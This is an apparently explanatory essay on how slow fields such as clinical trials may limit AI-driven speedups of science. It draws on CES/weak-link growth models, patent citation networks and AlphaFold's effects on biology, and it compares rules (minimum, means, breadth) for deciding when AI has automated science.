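Where no experiment is possible, an AI can test its theory only by waiting for evidence that nobody controls. Climate scientists wait for a trend to emerge from variable weather, and macroeconomists wait for events such as recessions. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, so a new theory of their causes could go untested for years.

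Whether this delays the automation of macroeconomics depends on what forecasters mean by automation. Human macroeconomists can't run the missing experiment either, yet people still accept their work as macroeconomics. If forecasters mean capability, an AI that matched the best macroeconomists would have automated the field, perhaps well before AI automated chemistry. If they mean speed, that AI might have changed much less, because economists could have a thousand times as many analyses and still disagree about what caused the last recession.

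## Do slow fields hold back fast ones?

A slow field holds back other fields only where they need its results. Mathematicians, for example, can keep proving theorems even if macroeconomists have to wait years for the next recession.

A new heart drug needs both a molecule from chemists and a trial from doctors. If chemists supplied a hundred times as many molecules but doctors ran the same number of trials, patients would get few extra drugs. Cheap electricity, by contrast, could come from either better solar cells or better nuclear reactors, so fast progress on solar cells could make up for stalled research on reactors. Economists call molecules and trials complements, and solar cells and reactors substitutes.

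Slow clinical trials limit the number of new drugs, which depends on both chemistry and trials, but they don't slow chemists' search for new molecules. So a slow field can hold back an outcome people care about without holding back any other field.

### One formula for both cases

Let A and B be the output of two fields, both starting at 1, and let Y be the output of something that draws equally on both, such as new treatments. One formula covers complements, substitutes and everything in between. Mathematicians call it the power mean, and economists call it the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

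Y = (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r)

The number r measures how easily one field can substitute for the other. Suppose AI raises A a hundredfold while B stays at 1.

| r | How the fields combine | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either can fully replace the other | About 50 |
| ½ | Each is a fairly good replacement for the other | About 30 |
| Approaching 0 | Their outputs multiply | 10 |
| −1 | Each needs the other | About 2 |
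| Falling without limit | Only the slower field counts | 1 |

For r = −1, A^r is 1/100 and B^r is 1, so their average is 0.505, and Y is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. Making A infinite would raise Y only to 2. This is Amdahl's law again, with the slow field in place of the waiting time.

The result also depends on how much of the slow field the outcome needs. If B had a weight of one-tenth instead of one-half, Y would be about 9 at r = −1. So two people who disagree about whether medicine will hold back progress may disagree about r, or about how much weight medicine should have.

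### Weak links in an economy

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies this formula to all the tasks in an economy. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. Because r is below zero, the tasks people still do are "weak links" that limit total output.

The idea builds on a 1967 observation by the economist William Baumol. Farming became much more productive, food became cheap, and farming shrank as a share of the economy, while services that improved slowly took up a growing share. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

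In one of their scenarios, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the economy gets ever closer to full automation without reaching it. Growth stays steady instead of exploding. The share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income because their work is the scarce part. Likewise, if AI automates the production of ideas this gradually, the tasks left to people can prevent an explosion of discovery.

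*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which corresponds to an r of about −2.3. At that value, the hundredfold rise in A would increase Y by only about 35 per cent. Even if nine out of ten equally important fields became infinitely fast, the total would rise only 2.7-fold, compared with tenfold at r = −1.

They chose such a low figure for two reasons. First, studies of how easily machines can replace workers nearly always find an elasticity below 1, and one review of many studies suggests an average of 0.3. Second, a computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. Computing became so cheap that the economy spends a smaller share of its income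 on it, as Baumol's argument predicts.

Both reasons concern machines and workers in the economy, not how easily chemistry can substitute for medicine, so applying the figure of 0.3 to science is a guess by analogy.

Jones and Tonetti's history of US automation may be more useful. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the old ones, 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened. If science followed the same pattern, AI would speed up discovery mostly by spreading to new kinds of research, and much less by getting better at mathematics once it was superb at it. The estimate relies on a measurement they call "heroic", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when.

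This model's forecasts vary widely with the assumed pace of automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, which represents an explosion in growth. Even in that case, growth accelerates slowly at first, and the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links.

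Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of their disagreement to their views on weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. But someone can accept the formula and still expect rapid growth. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest scenario Jones considers, largely because Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner. If AI and robots could do everything within 15 years, a low r would delay the growth explosion by less than 15 years.

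Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This example is already becoming dated, since AI agents now make some of those decisions. Jones also argues that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks. An attacker needs to break only one link, so for some dangers the fastest field matters most. An AI that is superhuman at software alone, for example, could help someone hack a bank or a virology laboratory.

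### Does science depend on its best work?

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Science is a strong-link problem*, a 2023 essay in Experimental History. He calls food safety a weak-link problem because one poisonous meal can kill, so inspectors sensibly look for the worst food. In a strong-link problem, the quality of the best matters and the worst does little harm. *A model of strong link science and peer review* compares a weak-link problem to an obstacle course that a team finishes only when its slowest member does, and a strong-link problem to a javelin contest that counts only the longest throw.

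Mastroianni argues in his Experimental History essay that science is like the javelin, because in the long run the best work is basically all that matters. A thousand bad papers on gravity didn't stop Einstein's theory from being right. In the formula, science would have a very large positive r, and Y would be close to 100.

But he is comparing good work with bad work, and a slow field causes a different problem from a bad paper. Researchers can ignore a bad paper, but they still need the results that a slow field hasn't produced. Drug discovery involves both problems. If chemists propose a thousand molecules for one target, only the best few matter, and the other 990 or so do little harm beyond the effort of rejecting them. The best molecule still needs a safe dose, a way to manufacture it and a successful trial, however good the chemistry behind it.

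His argument also assumes that people can eventually recognise the best work. Where tests are slow and scarce, as in medicine, bad ideas can delay the test of a good one. His claim is about the long run, but people who forecast AI timelines usually care about the next few years.

Mastroianni's argument is therefore strongest when applied to rival answers to one question, while the weak-link models best fit the different ingredients of one result. The second case is more relevant to whether slow fields hold back fast ones, so it is important to know how much fields use each other's results.

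### Which fields build on which

Patents contain some evidence, because each one lists earlier patents it builds on. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) uses these citations in 1.8 million US patents to map how knowledge moves between technologies. If patents on X-ray equipment often cite patents on electrical measurement, electrical measurement is "upstream" of X-ray equipment.

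One study used patent citations made up to 1994 to map which technologies build on which others. It then tested whether a technology produced more patents from 1995 to 2004 if the fields upstream of it, meaning those it builds on, had produced many in the preceding ten years. Two groups of technologies fit this pattern. Chemical coatings produced patents at a similar rate to nuclear and X-ray technology from 1975 to 1984. Over the next ten years, an important upstream field for coatings grew much faster than electrical measurement, which supplied about a quarter of the knowledge that nuclear and X-ray technology drew from other fields. After 1995, patenting grew twice as much in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

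Across 36 broad technologies, upstream patenting explained about 55 per cent of the variation in later patenting, partly because large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked at changes within each field over time, it explained 14 per cent. Upstream activity predicted later patents better than downstream activity did, which suggests that inventors were building on earlier knowledge and not just responding to customer demand.

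The links between fields are also local. Inventors mostly cite patents in their own field, and for outside knowledge they depend on about ten other detailed classes of technology. *Innovation network* (Kerr, 2016) says that advances can strongly affect nearby disciplines but rarely affect distant ones. So most slow fields probably matter little to most fast ones. Drugs are at the edge of the citation network, while electrical devices and materials processing are near the centre. The main results hold only if the data include at least some computing and communications fields. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's hope that a short list of technologies could drive the rest.

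Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) found in *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics* that information about neighbouring technologies improved forecasts of innovation by about 20 per cent on average. The improvement was 28 per cent when the forecasters also knew the neighbours' future rates of innovation.

Neither result measures r. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that a field benefits from a weighted sum of the knowledge upstream, which is equivalent to setting r at 1. Suppose a technology gets a quarter of its outside knowledge from one field, and AI makes that field a hundred times more productive. The total supply of upstream knowledge then grows about 26-fold with a weighted sum, but only by a third with r = −1. The citations could be the same in both cases, because they show which fields inventors use but not whether inventors could manage without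 those fields.

Patents also cite scientific papers. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones counted the citation steps between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. A paper cited by a patent is one step away, and the papers in that paper's reference list are two. About 80 per cent of papers with at least one citation eventually led to a patent, typically in two to four steps. Computer science was close to patents, while mathematics was among the fields furthest from them.

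This suggests that AI's proofs of 2026 will mostly affect technology through other fields, some of them much slower than mathematics. But citation distance probably overstates how isolated mathematics is, because engineers constantly use old theorems without citing anyone. A long chain of citations also doesn't have to take long if AI can do the work at every step.

### What happened when AI predicted the proteins

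AlphaFold is the best test so far of what happens when AI takes over almost all the work in one part of science. Biologists had taken about 50 years to determine the structures of roughly 130,000 distinct proteins. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released its first 365,000 predictions, which covered nearly every human protein. Hill and Stein studied how the predictions affected experimenters, basic protein research and early drug discovery.

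After AlphaFold's release, biologists went on depositing experimental protein structures in the public database at the same rate or slightly faster until early 2024, when the comparison ends. If predictions were good substitutes for experiments, they should have done fewer experiments. More than 60 per cent of the structures deposited near the end relied on data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects. They also didn't move much towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, although another researcher, Qian, found such a shift within narrow groups of proteins.

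Hill and Stein suggest several reasons. Structural biologists may prefer the work they trained for, though leading journals still publish it as often as before. AlphaFold also makes mistakes. Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 proteins and found that roughly a tenth of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, which can change when the protein binds to a drug or another protein. A chemist who wants to know how a particular drug fits may therefore still need the experiment.

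Meanwhile AlphaFold made part of the experiment easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. The last step is quicker if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut for just under half of the proteins with no known relative. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points, because a predicted structure can serve as the starting point.

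AI improved one step, but the total number of structures barely changed. The formula would predict this if r were well below zero and something else, such as growing the crystals, were the bottleneck. But a steady number of biologists with steady funding could also explain it. Harvard MCB's *ROCKET Launches Structural Biology Past AlphaFold* describes a different bottleneck: laboratories have been collecting more data since AlphaFold, and the main difficulty now is turning those data into accurate structures.

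The effect on basic research was larger. Hill and Stein compared about 547,000 well-studied or biologically important proteins. Only about 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions added much more information about the other 92 per cent. After the release, the number of papers about those proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers about proteins that already had structures, and by 2024 the difference was 35 to 40 per cent. Papers about proteins without earlier structures were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, so it is a likely cause of the increase.

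Researchers in Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, which led them to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and attach to Bouncer. They then did further experiments to confirm this.

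The increase is relative, so it may partly reflect biologists moving from familiar proteins to neglected ones rather than an increase in total research. That would still be valuable, because it would mean that missing structures had discouraged people from studying most proteins.

Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein and saw no clear shift towards the newly covered proteins in three years. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of their tests secret.

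Hill and Stein favour the explanation that a protein's structure alone isn't enough to prompt drug research. Before a company looks for a drug, it also wants evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, which usually takes experiments on cells and animals. Papers linking the newly covered proteins to disease have increased a lot, so the drug research may follow. Another possible explanation is that biologists had already determined the structures of all the proteins worth targeting. Hill and Stein doubt this because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of those.

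AlphaFold is good evidence that making one input very easy to get doesn't speed up everything downstream, but weaker evidence about an AI that could also do most of the other work. AlphaFold can't design an experiment on mice or decide which disease to study, and a more general system might speed up several of the slower inputs at once. Three years is also a short time in drug development, so the missing increase could be a delay rather than a lasting limit.

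### Links formed at human speed

All these data come from a period when inventors in every field could read, think and build only at human speed, although some technologies grew much faster than others between 1975 and 2004. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the network hardly changed from one decade to the next, with correlations above 0.9, but it might change quickly if one field became a hundred times faster than its neighbours.

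Researchers in the fast field would then have a strong reason to find replacements for whatever they were waiting for. AlphaFold has already led to one. Crystallographers used to need the experimental structure of a similar protein as a starting point, and now a predicted structure often works instead, though it hasn't replaced the whole experiment. Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight* quotes Ryan Hill on a related point, that when automation makes a task very cheap, people can take on tasks they couldn't do before. If such replacements are common, r will be higher in the long run than past data suggest.

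It could also be lower, because researchers presumably replace the easiest inputs first, and the ones that remain may have no substitute. A chemist can use a predicted crystal structure instead of a measured one, but nothing can fully replace finding out whether patients live longer.

Research budgets could give an early sign of whether slow fields are holding back fast ones. Suppose funders split their money equally between two fields, AI makes one of them a hundred times more productive, and funders then pay for each field according to what it adds. At r = −1, the fast field's share would fall from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent, much as food and computing became a smaller part of the economy. At r = ½, its share would rise to about 91 per cent, because funders would rely on it in place of the slow field. Real funders also respond to fashion and politics, so a change of a few percentage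 points would mean little. But if AI made mathematics and software almost free and a growing share of research money went to trials, fieldwork and laboratories, that would suggest that the slow fields were limiting progress.

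## Choosing the rule: every field, most fields or a weighted score

If AI makes some sciences fast and cheap but leaves others slow, forecasters need a rule for deciding whether science as a whole counts as automated.

Suppose AI can do these shares of the research in five fields (the figures are invented):

| Mathematics | Software | Chemistry | Clinical medicine | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
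| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A forecaster predicted that AI would have automated half of science by now. Whether she was right depends on how she combines the scores:

- **Minimum.** The lowest score is 0.25. This is a weakest-link rule.
- **Harmonic mean.** She divides 5 by the sum of 1/0.95, 1/0.90 and so on, which gives 0.43.
- **Geometric mean.** She multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, which gives 0.50.
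- **Arithmetic mean.** The ordinary average is 0.58.
- **Breadth rule.** She counts the fields that have reached one half. Three of the five have, which is a majority.

The first four rules are power means that differ in how far a strong field can make up for a weak one. AI has reached the milestone under the arithmetic mean and the breadth rule, but not under the minimum or the harmonic mean. It has only just reached the milestone under the geometric mean, with a score of 0.503 before rounding. If the true score in chemistry were 0.48, AI would miss the milestone under both the geometric mean and the breadth rule.

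The list of fields matters as much as the formula. Suppose we split ecology into land and marine ecology, and AI can do 0.25 of the research in each. The geometric mean falls to 0.45 even though AI hasn't changed, and three fields are no longer a majority because there are now six. If we instead split each of the strong fields, mathematics and software, into two with the same scores, the harmonic mean rises to 0.51.

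Splitting a field in two leaves the minimum unchanged if both halves have the same score. But if AI could do 0.45 of the ecology that relies on satellite images and only 0.05 of soil ecology, the minimum would drop to 0.05. Under a weakest-link rule, dividing fields more finely can therefore delay the milestone but never bring it forward.

The way predictions are grouped has already changed one score of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI progress with a scenario they had helped to write. Progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories of prediction. When they treated every prediction separately, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. They consider the category average a better guide.

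Weighting fields by spending largely solves the splitting problem, because the two halves of ecology share one budget. But it can also change the verdict. Suppose medicine gets $55 of every $100 spent on research, software $20, chemistry $15, ecology $7 and mathematics $3.

| Rule | Five equal fields | Ecology split in two | Weighted by spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.25, missed | 0.25, missed | 0.25, missed |
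| Harmonic mean | 0.43, missed | 0.39, missed | 0.37, missed |
| Geometric mean | 0.50, just reached | 0.45, missed | 0.41, missed |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.58, reached | 0.53, reached | 0.47, missed |
| Most fields at one half | 3 of 5, reached | 3 of 6, missed | 38% of spending, missed |

The split of spending between fields can also change. If AI made mathematics and software cheaper, funders might put $70 of every $100 into medicine, $12 into chemistry, $10 into software, $7 into ecology and $1 into mathematics. The weighted average would then fall from 0.47 to 0.39, even though AI had not become worse at anything. A forecaster can prevent this by fixing the weights in advance, much as statisticians use a fixed basket of goods to measure inflation.

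The choice of average matters unless the milestone is complete automation, because an average of five scores can't reach 1 until all five do. Few forecasts require complete automation. If "essentially" in Karnofsky's definition of PASTA means 95 per cent, the arithmetic mean would reach that threshold with four fields complete and ecology still at 0.75.

### Every task or every job

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Most of the researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply,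 and their combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance within 122 years, or by about 2138.

Both are weakest-link rules. The gap between the two dates has persisted, even though they should be close, since a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey that put similar questions to 2,778 AI researchers and got 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

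Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention the order of the questions as a possible explanation. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They may have had that job in mind when they gave their final answer, while people who read "every task" may have pictured something closer to an average task.

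Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. In 2023, researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50 per cent chance of "every task" 17 years away. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, although the two formats are logically equivalent.

The 2016 answers about AI research are inconsistent. Respondents expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. But the full group expected machines to be able to do "every task" in 45 years, and AI research is one of those tasks. Perhaps few respondents went through the tasks one by one.

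Grace and colleagues based their definition on one from an earlier survey, which asked only about machines that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. They note that this breadth rule should give earlier dates than their own, other things being equal.

The choice of respondents matters too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters, most with some experience in AI, who answered a question about the same "every task" milestone. Half expected it by 2030.

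### Scoring general intelligence

Researchers who try to define AGI also have to decide how to combine scores. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They divide thinking into ten abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics and visual processing, and weight them equally. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent in total, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

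GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total "could be misleading", since an AI could score 90 per cent and still be unable to retain anything new. They accept that other weights would be reasonable, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) criticises the equal weights, under which an AI that is very fast but remembers nothing still earns nine points for its speed.

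*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a stricter score than the ordinary average. It takes many power means of a model's ability scores, from the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean, and averages them. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent on this measure, compared with 58 per cent on the ordinary average (Fourati's figure), and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent, compared with 27. Fourati rejects using only the lowest score as impractical, because it changes only when the weakest ability improves.

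His method is good at exposing a serious weakness. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30 per cent, the ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 per cent to more than 50. However, the result depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he used 1 per cent instead, GPT-5's final score would be about 36 per cent, not 24. He points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult set of reasoning puzzles, but two scores on different scales can easily be close by accident.

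His method gives 0.50 for the five sciences, almost the same as the geometric mean. The stricter score makes less difference here because AI can do at least a quarter of the research in every field. It would make much more difference if the list included a science in which AI could do almost none of the research.

### What counts as a hit

Many forecasting questions about AI in science don't combine fields, because a single success is enough. *When will an AI-written paper first get published*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about the first such paper in one of the top 50 scientific journals. In early 2025, its 22 forecasters gave a median date of June 2029. State of AI's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* includes a prediction that AI agents will make one meaningful discovery from hypothesis to paper. For the Nobel Turing Challenge, an AI has to make a Nobel-quality discovery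 "fully or highly autonomously", according to Scientific American. Semafor quotes a researcher who is almost certain this will happen but doesn't know "if it will take 50 years or 10".

Success in such a question depends on AI's best work, which is the opposite of a weakest-link rule. These questions help test whether AI can do a kind of research at all. But one discovery, however brilliant, doesn't mean AI has automated even the field in which the discovery was made.

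The Forecasting Research Institute takes a different approach. It regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers several sciences separately. In August and September 2025, the typical expert gave these forecasts:

- **Mathematics.** There was a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040.
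- **Physics, materials science and medicine.** The share of papers that involve AI would rise from about 3 per cent in 2022 to between 25 and 30 per cent in 2030.
- **Drugs.** AI-discovered drugs would account for 5 per cent of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2030 and 25 per cent in 2040.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof a year after the survey, so the experts' 10 per cent now looks much too low. But even this question was ambiguous. Panellists disagreed about how much help was "substantial". Some thought the early dates were almost impossible whatever AI could do, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Two forecasters could therefore have agreed completely about AI but given different dates, one expecting the proof in 2026 and the other expecting the prize in 2029.

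The other questions have similar problems. A count of papers that mention AI in their abstracts will miss many that used it once AI is as ordinary as a computer and researchers stop mentioning it. One panellist wondered whether drugs found with older statistical methods would count as "AI-discovered".

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a weakest-link rule for occupations and a breadth rule for tasks. A footnote gives a different test, in which AI must beat the best human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical tasks. Under that wording, AI could fail at a whole occupation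 and still qualify.

The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such AI exists. Experts gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, their median date was 2050, and superforecasters' was 2047. A mathematician's job would clearly count, but a field ecologist's might not, because so much of it is physical. AI could therefore meet the whole definition without doing fieldwork such as collecting soil samples.

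A vote lets people use judgement where a formula would be too crude, but forecasts of a vote are easy to misread. In an earlier survey, the average expert thought that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. That is a forecast of how panellists will vote, not a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute reworded its report after readers pointed this out, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

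Questions about a single field can also need judges. The Manifold prediction market *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* depends on three people who will review the top 20 AI papers of December 2026. For each paper, they will decide whether an AI did nearly all the work after receiving one broad goal. Traders have put the chance at about 11 per cent.

A forecast with no rule is worse than one with any of these rules. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines this year's *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. When the report scores its past predictions, one with several conditions must meet all of them. By that standard, last year's ten predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. But the last of this year's predictions is simply "AGI 2027", and Lee objects that nobody will be able to score it without a definition.

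### The case for each kind of rule

A weakest-link rule fits claims about runaway growth. If research can speed up without limit only once it no longer depends on people, then one essential task that only people can do would prevent runaway growth, however good AI is at everything else. An average would hide that task.

But the rule makes sense only for fields that the growth requires. If mathematics and software were enough, the minimum in the example would be 0.90. Adding chemistry would lower it to 0.50, and adding ecology would lower it to 0.25. So most of the argument is about which fields are required.

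If the list of fields is long, AI may never meet a weakest-link rule, which requires every field to be automated. For example, some patients may always insist on talking to a human doctor before they join a trial. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. A similar exception for science would help, but people would disagree about what it covers. New fields would also make the rule harder to meet, because each would start with a score near zero.

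A breadth rule is much easier to date, because one slow field can't delay the milestone for decades and forecasters don't have to guess which science will be last. But AI can meet the rule while little changes for most people. In the example, most fields have reached the one-half threshold, but if AI did its share of the work instantly, chemistry would go only twice as fast and medicine about 1.4 times as fast. The rule also counts only whether a field has reached the threshold, so the result is the same whether AI can do 5 per cent of medicine or 49 per cent.

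An average is most useful for working out how much human work remains. If the five fields employed equal numbers of researchers, an average of 0.58 would mean that people still had to do 42 per cent of the work. That figure matters to a university planning how many scientists to train, but much less to a patient, who gains nothing from a high score in mathematics unless it leads to a treatment.

Some forecasters use a company's preference instead of a score. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. In effect the company does the weighting, since it knows which parts of the work matter most. The forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress.

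The same test could work in other sciences. A field station that had to choose between its ecologists and its AI would presumably keep the ecologists today. But nobody faces this choice, so outsiders have to estimate the answer from other evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an "automated coder" in a similar way in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and they had trouble making this estimate. They first relied on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but it was unclear what length would correspond to replacing a company's programmers.

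### Separate dates for separate fields

A forecaster can avoid choosing one rule by publishing separate milestones for different fields, each with its own date and test. The milestone for mathematics might be that AI proves half of the main theorems in a leading journal. The one for ecology might be that AI designs and runs most new field experiments at long-term research sites. Someone would have to write the ecology question from scratch, since existing forecasting questions mostly concern mathematics, medicine, the physical sciences and AI.

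Forecasters can see their mistakes sooner when the questions are narrow. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected AI's best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The set was small, but an error of that size should still make those experts reconsider their other dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too.

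The most obvious drawback of separate dates for each field is that people can't easily remember 20 dates or compare them with somebody else's forecast, as they can with a single date like 2035. A government may also want one trigger for new rules.

Separate dates also don't show when several fields will all have been automated. If a forecaster gives each of the five fields a 50 per cent chance of full automation by 2040, the chance of meeting a combined milestone by then still depends on whether the fields tend to be automated together.

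| Fully automated by 2040 | If the fields are independent | If they all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field | 97% | 50% |
| At least three fields | 50% | 50% |
| All five fields | 3% | 50% |

The five separate forecasts and the chance of automating most fields are the same in both columns, but the chance of automating every field is about 16 times higher in the last column. So two forecasters could publish identical lists of dates and still disagree strongly about when AI will automate all of science, if only one of them believes in a single general scientific ability.

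She can recover some of this information by adding conditional forecasts, such as the chance that AI automates ecology within ten years of automating chemistry. She can also publish a combined date, as long as she states the rule and weights. A reader who cares more about medicine than mathematics could then apply different weights to the same forecasts.
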